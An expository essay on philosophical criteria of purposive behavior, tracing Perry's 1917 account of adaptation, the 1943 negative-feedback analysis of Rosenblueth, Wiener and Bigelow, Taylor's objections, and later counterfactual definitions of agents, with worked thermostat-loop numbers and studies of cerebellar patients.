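# Feedback and Counterfactual Adaptation as Criteria of Purposive Behavior

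## What a criterion of purpose has to do

Goal-directed behavior, or purposive behavior, is behavior aimed at some outcome. People, animals and a few machines seem to show it, while rivers and falling stones seem not to. For more than a century philosophers, biologists and engineers have tried to say what the difference is without relying on an observer's judgment. Their proposals are criteria, meaning tests that a system passes or fails. Some test for control by an error signal, others for the ability to reach one end by many routes, and the most recent for behavior that would change if its effects changed.

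A criterion of purpose has to distinguish a torpedo homing on a ship from a stone rolling down a hillside into a valley. Ordinary physics explains the motion of both, yet most people would say that the torpedo was trying to hit the ship, and hardly anyone would say that the stone was trying to reach the valley floor. The torpedo turns when the ship turns, whereas a stone caught on a ledge stays there. This difference suggests a criterion but does not yet define one, because a stone that glances off a boulder may still reach the same valley by another route.

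### Why purpose looked suspect

Explanation by ends or purposes is called teleology, a term the philosopher Christian Wolff coined in 1728 from the Greek *telos*, "end". Many scientists have thought that it puts causes in the wrong order. Suppose we say that the torpedo turned left in order to hit the ship. The hit comes after the turn, so if the hit explains the turn as a cause explains its effect, a later event has produced an earlier one. Garson, a philosopher of biology, raises the same problem for organs. He asks how filtering blood can explain why a kidney is in the body, when the kidney must be there before it can filter anything.

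This worry about backward causation did lasting damage to teleology's reputation. In *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, von Glasersfeld (1990) quotes the philosophers Ernest Nagel and Bertrand Russell. Nagel called the belief that future events help to bring themselves about "a species of superstition". Russell held that "why?" can mean either "what purpose did this event serve?" or "what earlier circumstances caused it?", and that experience had shown that only the second question leads to scientific knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), the biologist Ernst Mayr listed backward causation as one of four reasons for the distrust of teleology in biology. The others were that teleology seemed to require a special life-force, seemed to conflict with mechanistic explanation, and attributed minds to things that have none.

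Another problem is that the future event may never happen. A torpedo that runs out of fuel before it reaches the ship was still homing in on it, but there was no hit that could have caused its behavior.

The usual reply is that something in the present or the past guides goal-directed behavior. Von Glasersfeld points out that a person looking for misplaced car keys has a clear goal, but past experience guides the search. The torpedo's rudder responds to noise currently arriving from the ship. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) analyzed purpose as control by negative feedback. They thought teleology had been discredited chiefly because people had defined it to include a cause that comes after its effect, and they proposed to drop that part of the definition and keep the concept of purpose.

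This removes the problem of backward causation but leaves the harder question of what makes the torpedo's path aimed and the stone's not. Every turn of the torpedo and every bounce of the stone has ordinary earlier causes, so the difference must lie in some fact about the present or the past, which a criterion of purpose has to identify.

### Criterion and explanation

A criterion of purpose identifies which systems have goals but does not explain why they have them. A physiologist can establish that a mammal holds its body temperature steady against heat and cold without knowing how mammals came to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists who took up the feedback idea after 1943 made roughly this distinction. They used negative feedback to explain goal-directed activity, and natural selection to explain why living things have such feedback systems. A thermostat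 has its feedback system because an engineer designed it.

Separating the evidence that a thing has a purpose from the explanation of how it came to have one lets the same criterion apply to animals and machines. It also prevents us from concluding that a thing has a purpose of its own just because somebody made it for one. A clock is made for a purpose, but as Rosenblueth and colleagues observed, there is no final condition that its movement strives toward, however orderly the movement is. The separation is not always complete, because a criterion may include history, for instance by requiring that a behavior occur because of effects it has had before. Part of the explanation is then also part of the evidence.

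A criterion should also count a torpedo that misses its target as purposive, and exclude things that produce a good result by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water about as well as anything could, but it is not trying to do anything.

### Perry's attempt of 1917

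In 1917 the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, set out to study purpose "as an objective phenomenon". Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that Perry and the psychologist Howard Warren, who wrote a year earlier, may have been the first to consider that a device like a thermostat could be purposive. Both wrote about a quarter of a century before the paper usually credited with the idea.

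Perry began by ruling out mere tendency. A body falling from rest has the velocity *v = gt*, where *t* is the time since the fall began and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its velocity at any moment depends on how long it has fallen, not on when or where it will land. Cooling water tends to freeze and a sliding body tends to come to rest. People single out these end states because they are striking, but the law of the process determines them in the same way as the states before them. Perry argued that an event happens for the sake of a sequel only if the fact that it has this sequel and no other helps to explain why it happens.

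Adaptation comes closer. In its simplest form, some outside influence alters the normal state of a system, and the system responds so as to cancel the alteration. With *O* for the normal state, *E* for the change that the environment imposes and *R* for the response, Perry's formula amounts to

*O + E − R = O*.

The system itself must supply *R*. A candle flame bends in a gust and stands up again when the gust drops. Perry did not count this as adaptation, because the flame did nothing to offset the wind; the disturbance ended, and the original causes worked as before. He said the same of a whirlpool. An ordinary clock approaches equilibrium as it runs down, but only a self-winding clock, which has an extra mechanism to restore the spring's tension, could be said to maintain one.

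The two machines that did pass were the governor of a steam engine, which cuts the supply of steam as the engine speeds up and raises it as the engine slows, and a house with a furnace and a thermostat. Perry called it accidental that human beings had designed these things, since similar mechanisms might have arisen in nature and how a thing was made is a separate matter from how it works. According to Nahas, Warren held instead that a self-regulating machine has only the purpose that somebody gives it.

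Perry then extended the pattern to cover growth and preparation. In growth, each response brings the organism one step closer to maturity. In preparation, the behavior offsets a disturbance that never occurs, because the behavior averts it. When a bird flies south in autumn, the flight as a whole offsets the winter as a whole, not the mild chill that triggers it.

Perry did not call any of these cases purpose in the full sense. They all fit the rule *E + R = C*, in which the environment (*E*) varies, the response (*R*) varies with it, and the result (*C*) stays constant or follows a fixed series. Given the rule, the response occurs because of the stimulus. The constant result follows from the rule and does not help produce the response. One could say that the response occurs *because of* the result only if the result were the independent variable, so that the behavior occurred when it led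 to that result and not otherwise. Perry thought that accident or natural selection could account for fixed mechanisms that follow such a rule, and he preferred to reserve "purpose" for adjustments that can be modified.

He allowed that it would not be nonsense to call the thermostat's set temperature good and an open window bad, but he thought it mattered more to distinguish the principles. The distinction is substantive, because a system can hold a result constant without that result making any difference to what the system does. Much of the later disagreement is about whether holding a result constant is enough to make behavior purposive.

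### What "objective" can mean

Perry wanted purpose to be objective, and so have most of his successors, but the word covers several claims of very different strength.

The strongest requirement is that a criterion attribute the same goals to the same things under every description, wherever someone draws the system's boundary and whichever of its features they record. Similarly, a table has the same length whichever end one measures from.

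A weaker claim is that experiment settles whether behavior is purposive once someone has chosen a frame. A frame consists of the system's boundary, the variables, the level of detail and the span of time, all chosen before any test. Speed is objective in the same way. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving fast relative to the track, and both statements are facts. Kenton and colleagues make only this weaker claim. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for acting on what they observe) if their actions influenced the world differently, and they write that which variables count as an agent's decisions and which as its objectives depends on which variables the model includes. Perry had already made a similar point, writing that compensation is visible only when one thinks of the organism as the system and treats events in its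 environment as accidents from outside, whether or not some larger system includes both.

On the weakest reading, calling a system purposive means only that talk of its goals is useful to someone. For example, it is quicker to say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees than to describe its switch. As Kenton and colleagues summarize the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", an agent is something whose behavior people can usefully understand as trying to optimize an objective. Kant held a related view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that human beings cannot help seeing organisms as purposive, but that this purposiveness is only apparent, a product of the limits of human cognition. Even Rosenblueth and colleagues first defined purposeful behavior as behavior that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and they admitted that the phrase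 was vague.

A verdict is observer-independent if nobody's attitudes or interests settle it. Verdicts of the first two sorts can meet that standard, but verdicts of the third sort cannot. It may be a fact that talk of goals helps a certain engineer predict a certain machine, but that fact is partly about the engineer. Showing that a verdict changes with the frame is not enough to show that purpose depends on the observer, just as the example of the sleeping passenger does not show this about speed. The objection is stronger if people can choose a frame to get whatever verdict they like. A defender of the middle position therefore needs a reason for preferring one frame to another, other than that it gives the expected verdict.

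### What would have happened otherwise

A record of what a system did is seldom enough to show that it had a goal. Suppose a crew fires two torpedoes at an anchored ship, one with a homing mechanism and one without, and both run straight and hit. Their tracks are identical, but they differ in what they would have done if the ship had moved. A statement about what would have happened under different conditions is called a counterfactual.

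An experimenter can test such statements by intervening, which means setting one thing from outside and letting the rest of the system respond. When things change by themselves, several may change at once. On a cold day the house loses heat, but the family may also light a fire and shut the doors, so it is hard to tell what the thermostat is responding to. Holding a warm cup against the thermostat's sensor changes only the sensor's temperature. An intervention can set the value of a variable, as the cup does, or change how a variable depends on its causes, as an electrician would by rewiring the heater so that switching it on cools the room.

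The criteria differ in which imagined change they use to test a system. A test can change the system's own state, by starting the torpedo from another bearing or the house from a lower temperature, to see whether the system reaches the same end. It can add an outside disturbance, such as a cross-current or an open window, to see whether the system compensates. Or it can change the effects of the system's actions, as the electrician does, to see whether the system then acts by a different rule.

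An object can pass some of these tests and fail others. A marble settles at the bottom of a bowl from any starting point and rolls back after a nudge, so it passes a loosely worded version of the first two. But Perry's point about the candle flame also applies to the marble, which does nothing extra to resist while the finger is pushing it. An ordinary thermostat does better, since it turns the furnace on when the window is open. The feedback account and the causal account of agents differ on whether it must also respond to the rewiring.

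Six examples are enough to show most of the disagreements. Nearly everyone agrees about the rock and the mouse, so misclassifying either one counts heavily against a criterion. People disagree about the thermostat, so how a criterion classifies it cannot by itself count for or against that criterion.

- A thermostat turns a furnace on when the room is colder than a set temperature and off when it is warmer.
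- A homing torpedo steers by signals that reach it from its target.
- A clock runs in a regular way and serves its owner's purposes, with no end state that its hands are making for.
- A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the lowest point wherever one lets it go.
- A rock blocks a pipe because it happens to fit, and it would be the same rock if the pipe were wider.
- A mouse seeking cheese heads for the side where the cheese usually is, and would head for the other side if the cheese were usually there and the mouse had been able to find that out.

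## Purpose as negative feedback: the 1943 analysis

The best-known attempt to define purpose objectively began with a problem in gunnery. By 1940 aircraft flew so fast that anti-aircraft gunners had to aim where a plane would be when the shell arrived. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) puts the shell's flight at up to 20 seconds, long enough for a pilot who turns from side to side to end up far from his original straight course.

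The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a machine that would predict curved flight. Wiener recalled after the war, in *Cybernetics*, that the task looked possible because a pilot can't fly however he likes. Too sharp a turn makes him lose consciousness, the controls take time to change the plane's course, and a man under fire tends to fly as his instructors taught him. The machine found statistical regularities in one plane's recent path and extended them. It could predict only a couple of seconds ahead, according to Najafi and Galison, and it never became a practical weapon.

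The idea that survived the project concerned the gunner. A person usually helped to point the gun, so Wiener and Bigelow needed a mathematical description of how people follow a target. They concluded that voluntary movement depends heavily on feedback, in which the difference between the intended movement and the actual one drives the next movement. When someone picks up a pencil, Wiener wrote, the amount by which the pencil is not yet picked up decreases at each stage. The nervous system must therefore receive information about that amount, either from the eyes or from the sense of where one's limbs are.

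Engineers already knew that feedback can fail by overcorrecting. If a steering engine corrects too abruptly, the ship's rudder overshoots, then overshoots further the other way, until the mechanism breaks down. If people also control their movements by feedback, some patients might fail in the same way. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness made people overshoot like this when reaching for a pencil. He immediately named a condition physicians called purpose tremor, which often accompanied injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement.

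The three men then wrote *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. Perry had already discussed two feedback devices in 1917. According to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the new step was to extend one analysis from such devices to animals and human intentions.

### Studying behavior from outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed to study an object only through its output and how that output relates to its input. Output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that modifies the object. They called this the behavioristic method and contrasted it with functional study, which examines an object's structure and inner organization.

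The method suited the wartime problem, since nobody on the ground could look into the cockpit. Najafi and Galison point out that if a plane rocked from side to side, it made no difference to the prediction whether the cause was a design fault, a clumsy pilot or a gusty wind. The method also lets an observer compare things that have nothing in common inside. Nahas cites a later paper in which Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote that different physical structures can give the same output for the same input. The drawback is that an observer who wants to know what temperature a thermostat is maintaining may not open the case and read the setting.

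"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behavior as any change of a thing relative to its surroundings. By this definition, a stone rolling downhill is behaving, and so is a shadow moving across a lawn. The category is too broad to be useful without subdivisions, and most of the paper is spent dividing it into narrower classes.

### The classification

The 1943 analysis first separates active from passive behavior. Behavior is active when the object itself supplies the energy of its output. A thrown ball is passive because its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive because it only controls energy that stays in the air around it. This rule excludes the rock in the pipe before the question of purpose arises. It probably excludes the marble in the bowl too, since the marble's energy comes from whoever lifted it to the rim, although a wound clock also runs on energy that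 somebody put into it. The distinction does not matter much in any case, since, as Nahas notes, the authors allowed in 1950 for passive behavior with a purpose, such as the swing of a compass needle.

Active behavior is either purposeful or random. Purposeful behavior is directed to a goal. By a goal the paper means an end state that brings the object into a "definite correlation" with some other thing or event, whether in space or in time, as when a torpedo strikes a ship. Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected the common opinion that all machines are purposeful. They excluded the clock and the roulette wheel, which is built to produce random results. Reaching a goal is intrinsic to how a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism works, but not to how a gun works, since a person can fire a gun either for a purpose or at random.

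Purposeful behavior may occur with or without feedback. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" distinguishes two engineering uses of the word "feedback." In positive feedback, part of the output returns as input and adds to the original signal, as it can in an electrical amplifier. In negative feedback, the returning signal is the margin of error between the object and its goal, and it restrains outputs that would otherwise go past the goal. The analysis of purpose uses only negative feedback. A torpedo that receives signals from its target ship throughout its run is guided by feedback. A snake striking at a frog is not, because the strike is over before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. A machine set to hit a lamp also acts without feedback if it has no sensitivity to light.

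Behavior guided by feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba simply follows the source that attracts it. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is going to be, so it must predict the mouse's path. The paper calls this first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must predict the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow is of higher order still. Prediction also depends on the senses. A bloodhound follows a trail without predicting anything, because it gets information about space from smell, but not about time. The authors thought that a rat's or a dog's nervous system probably could not manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this might be part of what separates humans from other mammals.

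They acknowledged that each division in their scheme arbitrarily picks out one interesting feature and groups everything else together. They could equally well have sorted behavior by whether output is proportional to input. They chose their divisions because these led to prediction, showed that purpose was an important concept, and applied to both machines and organisms.

### Two criteria in one paper

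The classification contains two criteria of purpose. Behavior is *purposeful* if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". Purposeful behavior is also *teleological* if the error, meaning how far the object is from the goal, controls it. The torpedo meets both criteria, while the striking snake meets only the first.

The phrase "may be interpreted" makes the first criterion too loose because it leaves open who interprets the behavior and by what rule. As the philosopher Richard Taylor complained in 1950, someone with enough ingenuity can interpret almost anything as directed at a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already conceded much of this, calling the definition "operationally largely meaningless". They kept the concept because a person who decides to drink from a glass selects the purpose and not the muscle contractions, which follow automatically. They therefore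 held that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact and not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. They also suggested that physiologists had failed to explain voluntary movement because stimulating the motor cortex with an electrode triggers a movement but not a purpose.

This is a reason to believe that some purposes are real, but it does not make the definition more precise. It relies on what people know about their own decisions, which the behavioristic method was supposed to leave out, and it does not help determine whether a torpedo's behavior is purposive.

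The second criterion requires showing that the difference between the object's present state and some final state controls what the object does next. It does not use the idea of a decision, and experiments can provide evidence for or against it. When the authors wrote that teleology "gains" in precision by their definition, they meant this narrower class.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides purposeful behavior into kinds with and without feedback, but immediately afterward it states, "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back." If that is true, the class without feedback, where the paper puts its example of the snake, is empty. The paper argues that some signals from the goal are necessary "at some time" to direct the behavior, but its definition of behavior without feedback excludes only signals that modify the action while it is under way. Nahas's resolution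 is roughly that a signal from the goal starts all purposeful behavior, but in teleological behavior, the kind with feedback, such signals keep adjusting it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" says that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback, yet it also describes a class of purposeful behavior without feedback. One way to reconcile the two is to require only that some signal from the goal direct the behavior at some time. That works for the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes, but not for the machine that hits a lamp without being sensitive to light, because no signal from the lamp ever reaches it. One can restore the signal by counting the person who saw the lamp and aimed the machine as part of the system, but then the purpose may belong to that person. Even the snake's glimpse of the frog is not negative feedback in the paper's sense, since it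 carries no information about how far the strike has gone astray. It is better to treat the statement that all purposeful behavior requires negative feedback as a slip and keep the two classes.

### The loop in numbers

Suppose a room has a heating and cooling system that, unlike an ordinary thermostat, adjusts the temperature in graded steps. Let *r* be the reference value, the temperature that the system is set to reach, and let *x*ₙ be the temperature after *n* steps. The error is

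*e*ₙ = *r* − *x*ₙ.

At each step the system changes the temperature by a fraction *k* of the error, so that

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ + *k e*ₙ.

Subtracting both sides from *r* gives the rule for the error:

*e*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *k*) *e*ₙ.

If a system corrects by *k* times the error, each new error is (1 − *k*) times the last. Suppose the system is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 12, so the first error is 8. With *k* = 0.5, each correction halves the error, and the room goes to 16, 18 and 19 degrees. With *k* = 2.5, the system overcorrects, and the room goes to 32 degrees, then 2, then 47.

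| *k* | Successive errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | Approaches the target from one side |
| 1 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | Reaches the target in one step |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 2 | 8, −8, 8, −8 | Swings back and forth without end |
| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | Overshoots by more each time |
| −0.5 | 8, 12, 18, 27 | Moves steadily away (positive feedback) |

The error shrinks only if *k* lies between 0 and 2. A stronger correction is therefore not always a better one.

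Late information can do the same damage as excessive correction. If the thermometer's reading is one step old, the system corrects for the previous error instead of the current one, and the rule becomes *e*ₙ₊₁ = *e*ₙ − *k e*ₙ₋₁. With *k* = 1.5, which settles down in the table, a steady error of 8 is now followed by errors of −4, −16, −10, 14 and 29. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Proportional and derivative control* analyzes a motor with this one-step delay and finds that oscillation begins once *k* passes 1/4. Without the delay, overshooting begins only above 1. The delay also halves the value of *k* above which the swings grow, from 2 to 1.

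### The cerebellar patient

Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that steers toward a moving light and overshoots badly. The overshoot produces a stronger signal in the opposite direction, so the machine overshoots again by more and misses the light. They compared it to a patient with cerebellar disease who shows no obvious disturbance at rest. When asked to carry a glass of water to his mouth, he moves it in swings that widen as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. They found the resemblance so vivid that they suggested the cerebellum's main function might be to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

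Wiener later compared the cerebellar patient with a man whose spinal cord no longer carried sensory signals from his legs. This man had to watch his feet as he walked, and he fell if blindfolded. He had lost the error signal, whereas the cerebellar patient still received it but, Wiener supposed, no longer responded to it in the right proportion.

In the terms of the table, that would make the cerebellar patient a case of *k* = 2.5. Recent experiments point to the delay instead. In *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control* (2020), Zimmet, Cao and colleagues had 11 patients and 11 healthy people of similar age bend and straighten one elbow to keep a cursor on a target that moved too irregularly to predict. The patients corrected their errors about as strongly as the healthy group but lagged further behind. In the researchers' model, the best explanation was that healthy people predict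 the results of their own movements before the delayed feedback arrives, and the patients do not.

Cao, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia*, tested 17 patients and 18 healthy people in virtual reality, with the arm free to move. The patients' corrections were about 25% weaker than normal and began after 144 milliseconds instead of 123. When the researchers simulated patients with corrections of normal strength, tracking became slightly worse. The weakness may therefore be a way of coping with the delay.

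The 1943 paper seems to have been right about where the trouble lies, though the simple explanation that the correction is too strong does not fit. Zimmet and colleagues also intervened on the loop by altering the cursor's movement on the screen to offset the patients' lag, and the patients then missed their targets by less.

The patient's case also raises a difficulty for the criterion. He is clearly trying to bring the glass to his mouth. Yet "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines teleological behavior by negative feedback, and it says that poorly damped feedback becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation. Taken literally, this means that his movement stops being teleological when it goes most badly wrong. A defender can reply that the criterion should depend on the direction of each correction relative to the error the system has registered. At *k* = 2.5 every correction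 is toward the target but too large, whereas at *k* = −0.5 every correction is away from it. This repair lets the criterion count failures as purposive, but the paper does not state it.

### What the criterion gains and what it leaves open

Control by error involves no backward causation, because the error exists before the correction. Rosenblueth and colleagues went further and called purposefulness "quite independent of causality". Nahas finds this odd, and thinks they most likely meant that causes belong to the study of a thing's inner workings and purposes to the study of its behavior. The argument requires only that every link in the loop is an ordinary cause, and Rosenblueth and colleagues saw no conflict between teleology and determinism.

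The other advantage is that the same test applies to machines and animals. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes how the two differ inside, contrasting proteins with metals and slow nerve fibers with fast electronics. These differences don't affect whether an error controls the behavior. A thermostat passes the test as fully as a mouse does, though it may not meet the later causal definition of an agent.

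A shrinking error is not enough to meet the criterion, however. A hot drink 8 degrees above room temperature may be 4 degrees above it after some minutes, then 2, then 1, matching the numbers of the well-behaved heating system. But the heating system relies on a temperature signal that can be wrong, and the drink does not. Holding the warm cup against the thermostat's sensor keeps the furnace off in a cold room, whereas nothing comparable can be done to the drink. Testing for such a signal requires an intervention, but it needs only inputs and outputs, so it is consistent with the paper's method.

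The paper defines the error as the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so the more precise of the two criteria still depends on interpreting which final state is the goal. The goal is sometimes easy to identify. Anyone who sees the room go from 12 degrees to 16, 18 and 19 can work out that it is heading for 20, because each rise is half the one before, though that observer has already decided to measure air temperature. The torpedo's goal is harder to identify. If it steers by sound, its goal could be described as the ship or as the loudest noise in the water, and on an ordinary run the error shrinks in the same way under both descriptions. The engineers who built it would say the goal is the ship. But if the ship tows a noisemaker, the torpedo will go for the noisemaker, and the 1943 definition gives no rule for deciding whether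 it has then missed its goal or reached it.

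## Objections to the feedback analysis

The 1943 definition leaves a lot to whoever names the goal, as the torpedo that chases a noisemaker shows. The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the definition on this and other grounds in October 1950, when *Philosophy of Science* printed his criticism, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and his rejoinder one after another. Taylor (1950) explained in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that the short 1943 essay had become important because of cybernetics, the new study of control and communication that Wiener's 1948 book had made famous.

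### Too many things have goals

Taylor noted that in the 1943 scheme even a static object, such as a lamppost in traffic, behaves whenever other things move around it. This alone is a minor problem, because the scheme relies on later divisions to narrow the class. But the division meant to separate purposeful behavior from the rest isn't much stricter. It requires the object to reach a "definite correlation" with something else, and the paper uses "correlation" only once, without defining it. Taylor took the term to have only its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation.

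Every process that ends leaves its object in a definite relation to something else. A stone that rolls down a hillside, for example, comes to rest a certain distance from the river. If such a relation is enough to make a final state a goal, then any state a process actually ends in can count as its goal, and no process that finishes can fail to reach it. Even a clock reaches a final state when its spring runs down. The 1943 paper excluded the clock because it does not strive toward a final condition, but the definition was supposed to explain striving. In his rejoinder, Taylor credited the philosopher C. A. Mace with a cogent 1935 argument that any actual result could plausibly be picked as the end.

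Requiring negative feedback should narrow the range of behavior that counts as purposive. Taylor restated the idea by saying that an object is under negative feedback when the effects of its behavior act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. He also discussed a magnetic compass needle. If someone pushes the needle away from north and lets go, it swings back, and whenever it overshoots, the earth's field pulls it the other way. If feedback amounts only to opposition of this kind, the needle meets the criterion, and so does the marble in the bowl.

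Von Glasersfeld, in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, objects that Taylor's wording leaves out the reference value. What a feedback device does next depends on that value as well as on the effect it has produced, so warming a room from 19 to 21 degrees shuts off a furnace set to 20 but not one set to 23. The compass needle comes to rest where the magnetic field puts it. The objection to Taylor's wording is fair, but an adjustable resting point does not distinguish the two devices, since a magnet laid beside the compass shifts the needle's resting point just as turning the dial shifts the thermostat's. A better distinction, which also separates the heating system from the cooling drink, is that the thermostat acts on a reading that can be false, while the needle has no reading.

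Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) could have excluded the needle for that reason, but in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* they classed its motion as passive and still thought it desirable to call it purposeful, with the resting direction as its goal. A definition that includes the needle cannot easily exclude a pendulum, yet Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, begins from the observation that people readily tell a woodpecker hunting for grubs from a pendulum returning to rest. "Purposeful" now covered many things that merely settle down, so only the narrower feedback criterion could still distinguish the mouse from the marble.

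Taylor also argued that nobody can pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo's run uses up fuel, stirs the water, hits a ship and destroys the torpedo. Of these results, the hit stands out because navies want to sink ships. In his rejoinder, Taylor added that Rosenblueth and Wiener's own description of a goal seemed to leave them no other way to choose among the results.

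The 1943 paper's description of roulette as designed for purposelessness is an example of the confusion he had in mind. Von Glasersfeld points out that a roulette wheel exists to produce random numbers, and its owner would regard it as a costly failure if it did not. Like the clock, the wheel serves somebody's purpose, even though its motion isn't aimed at any number. To separate the two, von Glasersfeld borrows the cybernetician Gordon Pask's distinction between the purpose *for* a thing, which its designer prescribes, and the purpose *of* a thing, which an observer describes. Someone who is tired of buying matches and designs a cigarette lighter prescribes its purpose. Archaeologists who dig up an unknown object and find that it produces a flame may conclude that this was its purpose, even though they can't ask its designer.

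The archaeologists could be wrong, since the flame might be a side effect. A torpedo provides more evidence. An experimenter can tow a noisemaker past it and learn that it steers by sound without learning anything about what the navy wanted. Taylor's claim is therefore too strong. Human purposes explain why the torpedo exists and why people care whether it hits, but an investigator doesn't need to know them to find out what it steers by. More than one description of the goal may still fit the results of such an experiment, and to that extent his objection holds.

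### The car that follows a man

Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in the earlier paper. They also said that his criticisms were weaker because he had never explained what he meant by purpose. They argued that if purpose is to be a scientific concept, people must be able to recognize it from the nature of the act, without speculating about what the acting thing is made of.

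In "Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior" (1950), Rosenblueth and Wiener described a car following a man along a road in order to run him down. They thought the analysis of the car's behavior would be essentially the same whether the car had a driver or mechanical sense organs and controls. An onlooker judges that the car is after the man because it turns when he turns and speeds up when he runs. An automatic car could do the same, so an onlooker who attributes a purpose in one case has no ground for withholding it in the other.

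The example is effective against anyone who thinks that metal and wire rule out purpose from the start. But it relies on a step from how we recognize a purpose to what a purpose is, and these can differ. A doctor may recognize measles by the rash, but measles is an infection. Rosenblueth and Wiener would have replied that science has no use for a purpose that makes no difference to behavior. That is a reasonable policy for choosing concepts, but Taylor did not have to accept it as an account of what people already mean by "purpose".

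It also matters whose purpose the onlooker has detected. If a driver is at the wheel, most people would say that the driver means to kill the man and that the car is the weapon. Without a driver, there are at least two possibilities. The purpose could belong to the car or to the engineer who built it, and the car's path would be the same in either case.

The car's path also does not always show what the driver intends. Suppose the driver only wants to frighten the man and plans to brake at the last moment. Until then, the car moves exactly as it would if the driver meant to kill him. An experimenter can still distinguish the two cases by putting a stationary dummy in the man's place and seeing whether the car brakes. The same test can show whether the automatic car's controls include an instruction to stop two meters short. The behavioral method can therefore distinguish more purposes than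 the original example suggests, provided that it covers what the car would do in situations that have not yet arisen.

### Taylor's alternative: belief and desire

In his rejoinder, Taylor accepted the rebuke for not stating his own view but denied that this weakened his criticisms. He pointed out that Perry had reviewed practically the same thesis in 1917. He also mentioned the psychologist Stevenson Smith, who in 1914 had described many such cases as "auto-adjustment" without connecting them with purpose. Smith's description raises a difficulty for the feedback analysis, because if "auto-adjustment" describes everything a governor does, somebody has to explain what calling it purposeful adds.

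Taylor's own account is that behavior is purposeful when the agent desires some outcome and behaves in a way it believes will bring that outcome about. He said an article by C. J. Ducasse had suggested this analysis. In *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*, Ducasse was answering the psychologist E. R. Guthrie, who had defended teleological explanation as more respectable than its reputation. Ducasse agreed, but thought Guthrie had distinguished mechanism from teleology much too loosely, and defining purpose by belief and desire makes the distinction stricter.

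An account of this kind must also require that the belief and desire cause the behavior. If a man at a concert wants to annoy his neighbor and believes that coughing would do it, but coughs only because he has a cold, he does not cough on purpose.

Of the six examples, the account easily excludes the clock, the marble and the rock, and Taylor meant it to exclude the thermostat and the torpedo as well. It allows for purposes that fail, since people can want what they never get. It also fits an asymmetry between agent and onlooker that the car example leaves out. Taylor remarked that an agent need not watch his own behavior to infer his purpose. The driver knows before he touches the pedal whether he means to kill or to frighten, but an onlooker has to wait and see what he does.

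The mouse is a harder case. It seems to be seeking the cheese, but it is not obvious that a mouse has beliefs about where cheese is. Taylor allowed for unstated beliefs. When a chair collapses under a man, we may say that he believed it would hold him, even if he had not thought about the chair. Taylor extended this broad sense to desire, so the mouse's behavior probably counts as purposive. But the evidence for the man's belief is that he sat down without testing the chair. If behavior is enough to show a belief that nobody has consciously formed, a defender of the torpedo can ask why its turning toward a sound doesn't show a belief that something lies in that direction. Taylor needs a rule for attributing unstated beliefs to mice but not to torpedoes, and if that rule refers only to behavior, his account of purpose rests on behavior alone, as Rosenblueth and Wiener's does.

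Appealing to desire raises another difficulty for anyone who wants to define purpose without presupposing it, because a desire is already directed at an outcome. Explaining the direction of behavior by the direction of a desire may be correct, but it doesn't explain how anything comes to be directed at all. The feedback analysis at least tried to explain that. In a letter to the journal the next year, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Moulyn (1951) suggested that the whole exchange had overlooked the psychological side of the problem, which seems unfair to Taylor.

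### Seeking what is not there

The objection to the 1943 analysis that did most to change later theories concerns missing goals. Suppose a man is searching his house for a key that fell into a river last week. His behavior is plainly purposeful, yet the key doesn't influence anything he does in the house, because it isn't there.

1. Purposeful behavior requires signals from the goal, at some time, to direct it.
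2. A thing that does not exist sends no signals, and neither does a key at the bottom of a river.
3. People sometimes look for things that do not exist or are not there.
4. Looking for something is purposeful behavior.
5. So some purposeful behavior takes place without signals from its goal, and seeking a thing is not the same as steering by signals from it.

The argument is valid, so a defender has to reject one of the premises. The wording of the 1943 paper might allow them to reject the first. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wrote that signals from the goal are necessary "if a goal is to be attained". Read literally, this concerns only goals that are attained, and the man never finds his key. But this reading helps only if their claim that all purposeful behavior requires negative feedback was a slip, and they would still have no account of what makes his search purposeful.

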